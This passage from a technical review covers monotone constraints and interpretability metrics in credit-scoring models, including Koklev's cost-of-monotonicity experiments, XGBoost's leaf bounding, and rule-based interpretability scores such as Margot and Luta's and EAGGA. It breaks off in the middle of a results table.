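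Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, call the missing condition pairwise monotonicity. It compares adding the same amount c to either of two features:

risk(recent + c, older) ≥ risk(recent, older + c)

The weak form requires this only when the two counts start out equal. It suits recent and older missed payments, because a sixth recent one may be less informative to a lender than a first older one. The strong form requires it at any starting counts, which suits differences in severity. For example, *Why Groups Matter* (2024) says an extra payment more than three months late should always count for more than an extra one that is less late.

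Chen and Ye trained an additive model on another public credit dataset, with constraints that enforced the weak form. It gave these scores:

| How late the payments were | None | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 59 days | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 60 to 89 days | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 days or more | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

In every row, the score rises with the number of late payments, and each extra late payment adds more than the same step in the row above. A borrower with one late payment in each of the two more serious categories has a score of 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.1. If they miss another payment and pay it after 45 days, the score rises to 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If they wait until day 75, it rises only to 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4, so paying later gives them a better score.

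This is hard to fix in an additive model with these features. Under the strong form, the smallest step in the more serious row must be at least as large as the largest step in the less serious one. If the more serious row levels off anywhere, the other row has to be flat throughout. Chen and Ye therefore let the three counts act jointly. In their new model, paying after 45 days gives a score of 3.1 and paying after 75 days gives 3.2. The AUC was 0.802, compared with 0.800 before, so the correction did not reduce accuracy. However, the reader has to look up a combination of three counts, and a lender would probably have to treat late payments as a single factor in its notices.

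A lender could avoid this by changing the features to separate counts of payments at least 30, 60 and 90 days late, so that the most serious ones appear in all three. Moving a payment from 45 to 75 days late then leaves the first count unchanged and raises the second. If all three effects are monotone, the predicted risk can't fall, and the model stays additive.

### Are logistic models easy to read?

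All the additive models above use the S-shaped curve of logistic regression. Dervovic and colleagues at JPMorgan argue that this curve makes the models harder to understand than researchers assume.

Their example is a feature with a coefficient of 1.61, so each one-unit increase multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by about five. Alice starts with a risk of 10%, or odds of 0.11. A one-unit increase raises her odds to 0.56 and her risk to 36%. The same increase raises Bob's risk from 25% to 63%. Risk rises by 26 percentage points for Alice and 38 for Bob, and if the lender treats 50% as high risk, only Bob crosses that threshold.

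They propose replacing the curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1:

risk = ½ + score / 5.2, limited to between 0 and 1

The coefficient then adds 31 points for everyone who stays within the limits. In a test of this, AI researchers and practitioners at the bank saw pairs of two-feature models without being told what kind they were. With the straight-line version, the 36 people in the analysis were only slightly better at predicting the direction of a change but much better at predicting its size, where correct answers rose by 23 to 50 percentage points. Still, most found neither version easier to use.

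The straight line reduced the AUC of the additive risk models by only about 0.003, but it turns any risk below about 7% into zero, and many ordinary loans are that safe. On data from the company Lending Club, about 80% of the predictions became exactly 0 or 1, so a lender could not use such a model to set interest rates.

The study therefore doesn't give lenders much reason to abandon logistic models. A refusal notice depends on which factors lost the most points, and the logistic curve does not change the order of those factors. But a lender should not expect staff to work out from the coefficients how much an applicant's risk would change. The lender could show them the recalculated probability instead.

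### What lenders adopted

*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes boosted trees with monotone constraints as the de facto standard in credit modelling. Neither the three-feature rules nor the two-layer model became the norm. The paper also notes that earlier monotone additive models took a fixed set of values for each borrower, while newer work applies the constraints to neural networks that read a borrower's history as a sequence.

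## What monotone constraints cost on five credit datasets

A lender that uses boosted trees can add monotone constraints by changing a software setting, but the constraints may reduce accuracy. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, trained models with and without constraints on five public datasets. The average loss of AUC ranged from 0.1% on a very large set of consumer loans to 2.4% on a much smaller set of Polish companies.

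### How boosted trees enforce a constraint

The additive risk model for the FICO data keeps its effects monotone by forbidding negative steps. Boosted trees have no separate curve for each feature, so the software has to enforce monotonicity in each tree while building it.

Suppose a lender requires that more missed payments never lower the predicted risk. Each leaf of a tree adds some amount to an applicant's log-odds of default. The program first tries splitting applicants by whether they have missed at least two payments. The values that best fit the data would be +0.10 for those who have missed fewer and −0.05 for the rest. This would lower the predicted risk for applicants who missed more payments, so the program rejects the split, however much it would reduce the error. It then tries splitting by whether applicants have missed any payment, which is allowed because the values are −0.20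 for those who haven't and +0.30 for those who have.

Later splits could still undo the constraint. Say the program next divides the first group by income and the second by how long they have been customers:

| Applicants | Best-fitting value | Value with a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments, low income | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| No missed payments, higher income | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Missed payments, long-standing customer | −0.10 | +0.05 |
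| Missed payments, newer customer | +0.45 | +0.45 |

With the best-fitting values, a long-standing customer on a low income would get +0.15 with a clean record and −0.10 after missing a payment. XGBoost prevents this by taking the midpoint of the two earlier values, (−0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.05, as the upper limit for every leaf in the first group and the lower limit for every leaf in the second. The customer now gets 0.05 either way. Every tree follows the rule, so their sum does too.

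The bound is sometimes stricter than it needs to be. If the program had divided both groups by income, values of +0.15 for low earners with clean records and +0.45 for low earners with missed payments would have satisfied the constraint, but the program would still have cut the first value to +0.05. Hu, Aramideh and colleagues (2023), in *Monotone Tree-Based GAMI Models by Adapting XGBoost*, quote an earlier argument that this matters little in boosting because the trees are shallow and later ones can correct the bias.

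LightGBM, another boosting program, also restricts splits and bounds leaf values. CatBoost adjusts the leaf values after each round of training. All three can constrain only features with a numerical order.

Several hundred trees are still unreadable when a constraint makes the direction of an effect predictable, so Hu and colleagues, who work at Wells Fargo, convert the trees into plots. They choose the most important pairs of features, train a monotone XGBoost model that may combine only those pairs, and sort its leaves into curves for single features and surfaces for pairs. On two simulated yes-or-no problems, this model had AUCs of 0.670 and 0.725, compared with 0.668 and 0.725 for a similar model without constraints. The true effects in those simulations were monotone, and Hu and colleagues note that the constrained model could lose some performance where they are not.

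The constraint applies to the whole model, not to each term shown in these plots. One of the simulated formulas is x₃ + x₄ + x₃x₄, with both features between −1 and 1. When x₄ is −0.5, raising x₃ by 0.1 lowers the joint term, x₃x₄, by 0.05 but raises the total by 0.05. A reviewer who looked only at the joint term would wrongly conclude that the constraint had failed.

### Paired models on five datasets

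Koklev trained every model twice, once with constraints and once without. Both versions used the same training and test data, the same features and the same set of up to 625 possible combinations of settings. The settings chosen for the constrained version could differ from those chosen for the unconstrained one, as they could at a bank that tuned its models properly.

The price of monotonicity is the relative loss:

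price in AUC = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints × 100%

Koklev also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of default and what happened, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. Lower is better, so the formula reverses the subtraction:

price in Brier score = (Brier with constraints − Brier without constraints) / Brier without constraints × 100%

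A positive price means that constraints made the model worse. The costs below are averages over XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost.

| Dataset | Training cases | Features | Constrained features | AUC cost | Brier cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (online loans) | 829,347 | 8 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit (consumer borrowers) | 105,000 | 10 | 6 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit (consumer loans) | 700 | 20 | 4 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
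| Taiwan Credit (credit cards) | 21,000 | 23 | 9 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy (companies) | 7,352 | 64 | 41 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

Koklev estimated how much of this could be luck by drawing 1,000 random samples with replacement from each test set and calculating the performance lost to the constraints on each one. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Both models were scored on the same sample each time, so an unusually easy or hard set of borrowers affected both.

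| Dataset | XGBoost, AUC cost (%) | LightGBM, AUC cost (%) | CatBoost, AUC cost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.1 (0.1 to 0.2) | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.0) | 0.1 (0.1 to 0.2) |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.3) | 0.1 (0.0 to 0.3) | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.3) |
| German Credit | 1.1 (−1.0 to 3.2) | 0.2 (−1.3 to 1.8) | −0.5 (−1.9 to 0.8) |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.8 (0.3 to 1.3) | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.7) | 1.2 (0.8 to 1.6) |
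| Polish Bankruptcy | 2.3 (0.1 to 4.4) | 2.9 (1.3 to 4.6) | 2.0 (0.6 to 3.5) |

Ten of the 15 intervals exclude zero, but a detectable performance loss can still be tiny, as it is on Lending Club. The loss depends much more on the dataset than on the program. CatBoost had the smallest average loss, at 0.6% compared with 0.9% for the other two, but it did not have the smallest loss on every dataset.

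### Why the cost was low on Lending Club and high on Polish Bankruptcy

The three constrained features on Lending Club were income, FICO score and debt as a share of income, and few people would dispute the direction of their effects. With more than 800,000 loans to learn from, an unconstrained model probably finds nearly the same effects, so the constraints have little to change. Koklev's plots for the FICO score fit this explanation, since the constraint mainly smoothed out small wiggles. The models were trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, so the small loss in performance also held for later loans.

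The Polish data describe companies using 64 financial ratios, and only 4.7% of the companies went bankrupt. The training data contain about 350 bankruptcies, and the model has 41 constraints. Koklev suggests that so many constraints restricted the model too much for the limited data, and that the number of constrained features relative to the amount of data may determine how much predictive performance is lost.

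This explanation is doubtful. German Credit and Polish Bankruptcy have almost the same number of training cases per constraint (175 and 179), yet their average costs were 0.3% and 2.4%. The German test set has only 300 cases, so the true cost there could be higher, but the measured cost doesn't support the explanation. A correct constraint should also help most when data are scarce, because it stops the model from learning chance patterns.

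Some of the 41 constraints may have been wrong. One requires that predicted bankruptcy risk never fall as long-term liabilities divided by equity rises. A sound company with liabilities of 50 and equity of 100 has a ratio of 0.5. A company with the same liabilities and equity of −10 owes more than it owns, but its ratio is −5. With everything else equal, the constraint forces the model to treat the second company as no riskier than the first. The bounds on leaf values may also have hurt performance, since every split on a constrained feature tightens them and most features were constrained.

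The share of constrained features doesn't explain the result by itself. Give Me Some Credit had constraints on 60% of its features, close to the 64% in the Polish data, and lost only 0.2%.

The Brier score, which was 12.9% worse with the constraints, worsens when predicted probabilities are too high or too low overall, and also when the model is worse at separating companies that fail from those that don't. A bank could fix the first problem by rescaling the predictions, and the effects would stay monotone as long as a higher score still meant a higher probability. But such rescaling can't improve the ranking, and the constrained models were 14% to 16% worse on the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on how well a model picks out the rare failures.

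One of the Taiwan constraints prevents predicted risk from falling as the credit limit rises. Koklev reports checking every direction against the training data, but banks tend to give higher limits to customers they trust, so a higher limit could at least as plausibly indicate lower risk. If the direction was wrong, the 1.1% performance loss on this dataset is partly due to a mistake that a lender could correct.

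### Reversing the constraints

Koklev then turned every constraint around and retrained the XGBoost models, so that, for example, a higher income could never lower the predicted risk.

| Dataset | AUC cost, intended directions | AUC cost, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| German Credit | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.8% | 5.6% |
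| Polish Bankruptcy | 2.3% | about 3.7% |

The average drop in performance rose from 0.9% to 8.6%. If risk rises with a feature but the model may only let it fall, the model can usually do no better than a flat effect, which amounts to ignoring the feature. The test therefore shows roughly how much each model relied on its constrained features. Performance fell most on Give Me Some Credit because its six constrained features include all three counts of late payments.

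These results support the intended directions as a group, at least for the consumer datasets. They don't confirm each direction separately, because Koklev reversed them all at once. A lender could learn more by removing one constraint at a time and checking whether the model improves. This would be especially useful for the Polish data, where the intended constraints reduced performance more than half as much as the reversed ones did. Koklev suggests that losses this close may be a reason to reconsider the directions.

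### When the weight on monotone effects matters

A lender can express the weight it gives to monotone effects as the largest loss of AUC it would accept to get them. Suppose the limit is 0.01. If a model for Lending Club has an AUC of 0.70 without constraints, a 0.1% loss is 0.0007, so the lender chooses the constrained model. It would make the same choice if its limit were 0.001, a tenth as large. The exact weight matters little in such a case, and the lender could just as well require monotone effects.

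If a model for the Polish companies has an AUC of 0.90, a 2.4% loss is about 0.022. The lender would now reject the constrained model unless it was willing to give up more than twice as much accuracy. The decision here depends on the weight the lender gives to monotonicity, so the lender should be ready to defend that weight. The loss is still smaller than the 0.054 gap between logistic regression and CatBoost in the 2026 credit comparison, which a bank might accept by keeping its old scorecard.

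AUC may also be the wrong measure for setting the weight. A lender that only accepts or refuses applicants mostly needs a good ranking, but one that sets interest rates from predicted probabilities should also look at how much the constraints worsen the Brier score. On the Polish data, this could change the weight it chooses.

The lender can apply only some of the 41 constraints. Koklev recommends constraining the features with the strongest economic case and leaving those with mixed evidence, such as age, unconstrained. That may recover much of the lost accuracy while keeping constraints on the effects that an applicant or reviewer is most likely to question.

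### What the five datasets can't show about a lender's own portfolio

None of the five datasets has both many constrained features and many cases, though a big bank's data may well have both. The two largest have only three and six constraints. A bank with a million loans and 150 constrained features can't tell from Koklev's results whether its model's loss in performance would be closer to 0.1% or 2.4%.

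*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, a paper from October 2026, reports a test on 300,000 cases from the lender Home Credit. Constraining 147 of the 229 features lowered the AUC from 0.814 to 0.809, or about 0.6%. The share of features constrained was the same as in the Polish data, but the drop was a quarter as large. However, the study chose the directions of the constraints from the development data instead of from economic reasoning, which makes a small drop more likely. The figures also come from a single training run, and the paper gives no uncertainty interval for the difference in AUC.

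Koklev's intervals leave out part of the uncertainty too. They show how the measured effect of the constraints varies with the choice of test cases, but Koklev split each dataset into training and test data only once. A different split would have produced different models and perhaps a different effect.

The consumer datasets also contain only people who got credit, so these tests can't show whether a constraint improves or harms predictions for applicants a lender would normally refuse. A percentage change in AUC doesn't measure the financial effect, which depends on the size of the loans and the lender's cutoff.

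A lender can answer most of these questions by repeating the paired comparison on its own records. It only has to train each model twice, and it should test both versions on loans made after the training period.

### Constraining every month of a borrower's history

Koklev's constraints apply to the model's input features. Many of these features summarise a borrower's history, and a model can be monotone in a summary without being monotone in the history behind it.

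A credit model might use a feature that measures how much a borrower's debt has grown in six months, with a constraint that faster growth never lowers the predicted risk. A borrower who owed $2,000 six months ago and owes $3,000 now has growth of $1,000. If they had owed $2,800 six months ago, the growth would be only $200, so the model could rate them as safer for having owed more. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, rules out features like this with a stricter condition, that higher debt in any past month can never lower the predicted risk.

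In the companion paper on Home Credit, Tan says that regulated credit scoring requires this condition, which overstates the law. Tan is more careful in the other paper, describing the condition as a normative commitment rather than a regulatory mandate.

The basic model keeps two running figures for each borrower:

levelₜ = α × levelₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ)

peakₜ = the larger of peakₜ₋₁ and g₂(xₜ)

Here xₜ is the exposure in month t, such as the share of a credit limit in use, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the influence of old months fades. The functions g₁ and g₂, and the function that combines the final level and peak into a score, can never fall as x rises. The model learns α and all three functions from the data.

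With α = 0.5 and no other adjustment, a borrower who used 40%, 90% and then 20% of their limit over three months ends with a level of 75 and a peak of 90. If they had used 60% in the first month, the level would be 80 and the peak would still be 90, so the score couldn't be lower than before.

On synthetic data, this guarantee barely reduced AUC. Tan compared the model with two unconstrained neural networks on five kinds of simulated risk, and the loss was 0.0017 at the most pessimistic ends of the intervals. In tests on two kinds of risk, which included deliberate searches for failures, the unconstrained models broke the rule in 38% to 40% of cases. Penalising violations during training only reduced this to about 35%, while the constrained model never broke the rule. But Tan wrote the simulations so that risk rose with every exposure. The small loss therefore applies when the constraint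 is correct, and the simulations don't measure how often that is true for real borrowers.

The companion paper uses real data, and there the cost depends on how much else the lender gives up. These are the AUCs for Home Credit, before and after adding three features learned by a monotone network of this kind:

| What the boosted trees could use | AUC | Change from the learned features |
|---|---|---|
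| All 229 features, no constraints | 0.814 | −0.001 |
| All 229 features, 147 constrained | 0.809 | 0.000 |
| Only the 147 constrained features | 0.801 | 0.000 |
| Only 13 summary scores | 0.646 | +0.041 |

Most of the performance loss comes from dropping the 82 features with no clear direction, which is necessary if every feature must have a constraint. Constraining the other 147 reduced performance less. The learned features help only when the model has very few other inputs. A lender can also get a monotone history without them, by feeding averages, maximums and counts of months over a limit into constrained trees. These summaries can never fall when the exposure in some month rises, so the trees give the same guarantee.

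The learned features were also unreliable when the economy changed. In a test that trained on US mortgages made up to 2005 and predicted defaults on those made from 2007 to 2009, they helped or hurt depending on the random start of training. A version that used unemployment and house prices to adjust how quickly the weight on older months declines and how much each exposure counts did better, raising the AUC by 0.015 to 0.021 on loans held by Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, and by 0.006 to 0.013 on those of its rival Freddie Mac. The guarantee still holds because a borrower's own debts don't affect these economic figures. For mortgages made in 2020 and 2021, the gain was much smaller at Fannie Mae and not clearly above zero at Freddie Mac.

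### A monotone score can still be unfair

A monotone constraint compares otherwise identical applicants with better or worse records, not groups of people. Koklev's Taiwan models show the difference, because one of their nine constraints applies to marital status. The dataset codes marital status as a number, and the constraint prevents the models from predicting a lower risk for single people and others than for otherwise identical married people. The effect is monotone, but US law forbids lenders to score marital status at all.

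Less obvious features can have a similar effect. If one group has lower incomes on average, a model in which higher income never raises the predicted risk may reject applicants from that group more often, and the constraint does not reveal or prevent this.

*Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* points out that a score that responds to economic conditions in each state also needs fair-lending checks by region. Two borrowers with the same payment history could get different scores because unemployment is higher where one of them lives. The lender would also have to give accurate reasons for a refusal when only the economy, not the applicant's record, had changed.

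## Formulas that score interpretability

Koklev's experiments measured how much monotone effects reduce accuracy. To compare that loss with the value of a shorter model, a lender or factory also needs to measure how sparse and how monotone a model is. Researchers have proposed several formulas, some for rating a type of model before anyone has trained it, others for rating a set of rules or a particular trained model. Formulas that add criteria together need weights, and their designers have usually made the weights equal.

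### Star ratings for types of model

Sudjianto and Zhang offer a template for rating types of model on additivity, sparsity, linearity, smoothness, monotone effects and three other characteristics. Visualizability is how easily someone can plot the feature effects. Projection means combining several features into a weighted sum, which is easier to read if it has few terms. Segmentation means splitting the cases into groups with a separate model for each, and fewer groups are better. The template also has a blank row for anything else the user cares about.

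Each characteristic gets one to four stars:

| Stars | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 4 | The model has the property automatically |
| 3 | A constraint can easily give it the property |
| 2 | A constraint can roughly give it the property |
| 1 | The model cannot have the property |

Models get separate ratings for explaining one case and for explaining their overall behaviour. Generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, get four stars for additivity because they always add up separate effects. They get three for sparsity because they use every feature unless someone adds a penalty such as the lasso's. They also get three for monotone effects, presumably because an effect can run in the wrong direction unless someone constrains its sign.

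These are the ratings for overall behaviour:

| Type of model | How it works | Sparsity | Monotone effects | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear model | Adds up features multiplied by coefficients | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| GAMI-Net | Adds up curves and surfaces learned by small neural networks | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| ExNN | Forms weighted sums of features, passes each through a curve and adds the results | 3 | 2 | 3 |
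| Sparse ReLU network | A neural network equivalent to many linear models, each for one region of the data | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| SIMTree | A decision tree whose leaves each contain one weighted sum and one curve | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |

The overall rating is a summary judgment, without weights. Suppose a user wanted to add weights for the two properties that matter most to factories and lenders, giving sparsity a weight of w and monotone effects the rest:

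combined stars = w × sparsity stars + (1 − w) × monotonicity stars

The generalized linear model scores 3 for any w. GAMI-Net, ExNN and the ReLU network each score 3w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + w, and SIMTree scores 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w. SIMTree is therefore always one star below the three neural networks. The generalized linear model scores higher than them unless w is 1, when they tie. A factory that put 90% of the weight on sparsity would get the same order as a lender that put 90% on monotone effects.

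Changing how the weight is split cannot reverse the order of any pair, because the stars describe what a type of model can do. A logistic regression model gets three stars for sparsity whether it uses six sensors or all 409.

Sudjianto and Zhang's own case study shows the same problem. They trained a small ReLU network on 16,000 mortgage records, half of them defaults. The network was equivalent to 62 linear models, each covering its own region of the data. Fourteen of those regions contained either a single record or records that all had the same outcome. Merging the regions left three, which a new network with three neurons could represent. The new network's AUC on test loans was 0.837, compared with 0.832 for the original. It is also far easier to read, but the template gives both networks the same stars because it has one set for all ReLU networks.

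The basis for the overall ratings is also unclear. SIMTree and the ReLU network both get 2.5 stars, although the ReLU network has one more star for sparsity, one more for monotone effects and two more for smoothness. SIMTree leads only on visualizability, by one star. If projection is left out because only one of them has a rating for it, a weighted average would give them equal scores only if the weight on visualizability equaled the weights on sparsity and monotone effects plus twice the weight on smoothness, which Sudjianto and Zhang may not have intended.

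The template is more useful for ruling out types of model before training. SIMTree, for example, gets three stars for monotone effects when explaining a single case but only one star for overall behaviour. A lender could make missed payments raise the predicted risk within each leaf, but another missed payment might move an applicant to a different leaf with a lower risk. A lender that requires monotone effects can therefore reject SIMTree without training it.

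### Agreement with expected directions

A model can be monotone in a direction that makes no sense. In *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective* (2011), Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues therefore judge models on accuracy, comprehensibility and justifiability. They introduce a measure of justifiability and apply it to credit scoring and to predicting which customers will leave a company (churn).

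Verbeke, one of the four authors, explains the idea further in a doctoral thesis, *Profit driven data mining in massive customer networks*. Verbeke calls a model justifiable if it is intuitively correct and in line with domain knowledge. A model is acceptable for use only if it is accurate, comprehensible and justifiable, so great accuracy can't make up for an absurd effect.

In Verbeke's churn experiments, the program Ripper produced small rule sets that people could understand but that might contradict what the company knew about its customers. AntMiner+, which accepted monotone constraints, produced intuitive rules but caught a smaller share of the customers who left.

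The simplest check is to compare the signs of a logistic regression's coefficients with the expected ones. For trees and rules, *Domain knowledge integration in data mining using decision tables* proposes converting the model into a table with a decision for every combination of conditions, which an algorithm then searches for violations. A lender's table might look like this:

| | No late payments | One | Two or more |
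|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| High income | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

Applicants should never be approved because they have more late payments or refused because they have a higher income. Two of the table's seven pairs of neighbouring cells break these rules. An applicant with a low income is approved after a second late payment, and an applicant with two late payments is refused for earning more.

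A score that counted pairs would be 5/7, or 71%. Both violations come from the approval in the top right box, so if only 0.5% of applicants fall in that box, a score that counted applicants could be 99.5%. A lender that reports a justifiability score therefore has to say what it counted. If it requires justifiability, it should reject this model under either score.

Verbeke also developed RULEM, a method that finds monotonicity violations in a set of rules and adds rules to remove them. In tests, it preserved accuracy and guaranteed monotone decisions, but made the rule sets slightly larger. A lender would probably accept a few extra rules for that guarantee. Two related measures, RULEMS and RULEMF, score how closely a set of rules agrees with the expected monotone directions.

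Measures like these can't represent an expectation that depends on other features. In Sudjianto and Zhang's mortgage study, the longer a loan had gone without a default, the less likely weak borrowers were to default and the more likely strong borrowers were. They consider both patterns consistent with credit theory. A rule that the effect must always run in one direction would count one of them as a violation.

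The same limitation matters more in a factory, where what an engineer knows, such as an oven's best temperature, often can't be expressed as a monotone effect. Martens and colleagues' framework includes a taxonomy of constraints from domain knowledge, so justifiability can in principle cover more than monotonicity. But a high score would mean very little for sensors the engineer has no expectations about.

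### Adding up accuracy, stability and simplicity

Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, produce a single number for any method that generates rules or trees. It has three parts:

predictivity = 1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

stability = 2 × rules found in both runs / (rules in run 1 + rules in run 2)

simplicity = fewest conditions in any of the compared models / conditions in this model

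The baseline always predicts the average, or the most common class. To measure stability, Margot and Luta split the training data in half at random and train on each half. If one run gives five rules, the other gives seven, and three are the same, the stability is (2 × 3)/(5 + 7) = 0.5. Two runs will almost never choose the same threshold, so thresholds count as equal if they fall in the same band of the feature's values. The number of conditions is the total over all rules.

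The final score is

α₁ × predictivity + α₂ × stability + α₃ × simplicity

where the weights add up to 1. Margot and Luta say the analyst should choose weights to suit the objective, but they use a third for each and leave the best choice to future work. They also tried making each weight inversely proportional to the variance of its part, which gave very similar results. That alternative depends on the spread of the scores, so it doesn't reflect what a factory or lender needs.

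They compared five methods on six regression datasets. SIRUS, a method designed for stability, scored highest on all six. This result depended heavily on the weights. The table shows the results for predicting ozone levels from the weather, with two other sets of weights added for comparison. Each set lists the weights for predictivity, stability and simplicity, in that order.

| Method | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Equal weights | Weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | Weights 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 |
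|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tree | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| RuleFit | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.26 | **0.67** |
| Node Harvest | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Covering Algorithm | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.59 | **0.62** | 0.56 |
| SIRUS | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.29 | **0.63** | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Moving a few points of weight to simplicity puts the Covering Algorithm first. RuleFit, the most accurate method, goes from last to first if accuracy gets almost all the weight. Even with equal weights, stability affects the ranking nearly five times as much as predictivity, because stability varies by 0.89 between the five methods and predictivity by only 0.19.

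A model can score high without being useful. On a wine-quality dataset, a decision tree made only 13% fewer errors than always guessing the most common grade, but it scored 0.71 because of its perfect stability and near-perfect simplicity. Margot and Luta acknowledge that the other parts of the score may not be worth looking at if accuracy is too low. A user could require a minimum accuracy before calculating the score.

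Because simplicity is relative to the shortest model in the comparison, adding a poor model can change which of the others wins. In this invented example, all three weights are equal:

| Model | Predictivity | Stability | Conditions | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.80 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1 | | 0.35 |

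A initially scores higher than B. Adding C, a nearly useless rule with a single condition, to the comparison lowers A's simplicity from 1 to 0.1 and B's from 0.25 to 0.025, which puts B ahead even though neither A nor B has changed. Margot and Luta warn that the score makes sense only within the set of methods compared. They suggest that a survey of how large a rule set people would accept could provide a fixed standard for simplicity.

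Stability is the most valuable part of the formula for a factory, because it would give a low score to a method that attributes faults to the heater sensor in March and the gas inlet in April. However, it compares only the wording of rules, so the score would be just as low if the two sensors were exact duplicates and the rules always gave the same predictions. Simplicity is less suited to an engineer's needs because it counts conditions instead of sensors. The seven rules of the Rodez spindle tree have 21 conditions on six frequencies, and they would get the same simplicity score if each condition used a different frequency.

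This formula can't capture a lender's main concern, because no part of it depends on the direction of an effect. The two approval rules for the FICO data have only six conditions and would score very well on simplicity, even though an applicant can be refused for having one more satisfactory account.

### Equal weights in 2026

In *SR4-Fit*, Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026) extend the Margot and Luta score to evaluate the SR4-Fit method, which takes rules from a random forest and keeps a small number of them. They split simplicity into the number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule, and give predictivity, stability and these two parts a weight of 0.25 each.

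The split responds to a weakness that Margot and Luta had pointed out in their own formula, which gives the same score to 100 rules with one condition each and to one rule with 100 conditions. With equal weights, these two models still tie if they are the only ones compared, because one gets the top mark for number of rules and the bottom mark for length, and the other gets the reverse. To separate them, someone has to decide whether many short rules are easier to read than one very long one.

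Murali Krishnan and Hougen also calculate a Rule Understandability Score, which leaves out predictivity and weights the other three parts at one third each. They plot it against accuracy and look for models that are better on both. They say this avoids having to weight understandability against accuracy, which is true, but the understandability score still contains three weights.

Its values also depend on which other models are in the comparison. The formula rescales the number of rules and their length to each run from 0 to 1. If two models with 20 and 200 rules are the only ones compared, they score 1 and 0 for number of rules. Adding a random forest of 9,000 rules changes their scores to 1 and 0.98, so the tenfold difference almost disappears. Murali Krishnan and Hougen report a similar effect. SR4-Fit and RuleFit scored about 0.90 to 0.94 for understandability on regression tasks and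 0.63 to 0.74 on classification tasks, mainly because the random forest did much worse in regression.

Their two scores can disagree about the same models. Averaged over eight public regression datasets, SR4-Fit beat a decision tree on accuracy (0.64 to 0.55) and understandability (0.93 to 0.71). On the four-part score, which combines the same components, the decision tree came first on four of the eight datasets and SR4-Fit on two, and the tree's average was slightly higher. If one model beats another on every component, a weighted sum can't rank it lower, so the two calculations probably scale the components differently.

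Like the earlier formula, this one has no term for monotone effects. Adding a fifth, equally weighted term would be easy, but shorter rules could then offset a reversed effect in the score of a lender's model.

### Measuring the trained model

The authors of the formulas above either rate types of model or count rules. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas define three measures that apply to any trained model of tabular data. For a table with p features, they are:

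NF = features that can change the prediction / p

NI = pairs of features that interact / (p(p − 1) / 2)

NNM = features with a non-monotone effect / p

Lower is better for all three. Two features interact if the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. If A interacts with B and B with C, the pair A and C counts too, which penalises effects that involve three or more features.

The number of features and interactions can often be read directly from the model, for example from the splits in its trees. Proving that an effect never reverses is harder, because a test might miss a combination of values where it does. Schneider and colleagues therefore look at the training settings and count a feature as monotone only if a constraint or the form of the model guarantees it. This suits a lender, which wants a guarantee, but it can make an unconstrained model look worse than it is.

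The Rodez tree, for example, uses 6 of 409 frequencies, so NF is 1.5%. All six belong to one connected tree, so they form 15 interacting pairs out of a possible 83,436, or 0.02%. The team trained the tree without constraints, so all six count as non-monotone and NNM is also 1.5%. Unlike the τ and ε score, these measures include the number of features.

### Searching for the Pareto set

Schneider and colleagues treat accuracy and the three measures as four separate criteria. They estimate the Pareto set, the models that can't improve on one criterion without getting worse on another, and let the user choose among them.

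The search, called EAGGA, imitates evolution. Each candidate consists of settings for XGBoost and a sorting of the features into groups. One group holds the features the model may not use. Features in any other group may interact with each other but not with those outside it, and the whole group is either monotone or unconstrained. The search works as follows:

1. Create 100 candidates, using quick tests to guess which features matter, which pairs interact and which effects are monotone.
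2. Train each candidate and record its AUC and the three measures.
3. Pick parents, favouring candidates that few others beat and that differ from the rest.
4. Combine parents by moving groups of features from one to the other, then make some random changes.
5. Add ten new candidates at a time, keep the best 100 and repeat until time runs out.

If a trained model ignores some of the features it was allowed to use, the search moves them to the unused group.

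The tests covered 20 yes-or-no prediction tasks, each with 4 to 970 features and repeated ten times. They compared the search with XGBoost, a random forest, an elastic net (a linear model that combines the lasso and ridge penalties) and an explainable boosting machine (an additive model built from small trees, including some that use pairs of features). Each method had eight hours on one processor. The table shows how often the search found a model that was at least as good as the other method's on all four criteria and better on at least one.

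| Rival | Beaten by the search | Beaten when the search used trees of depth two |
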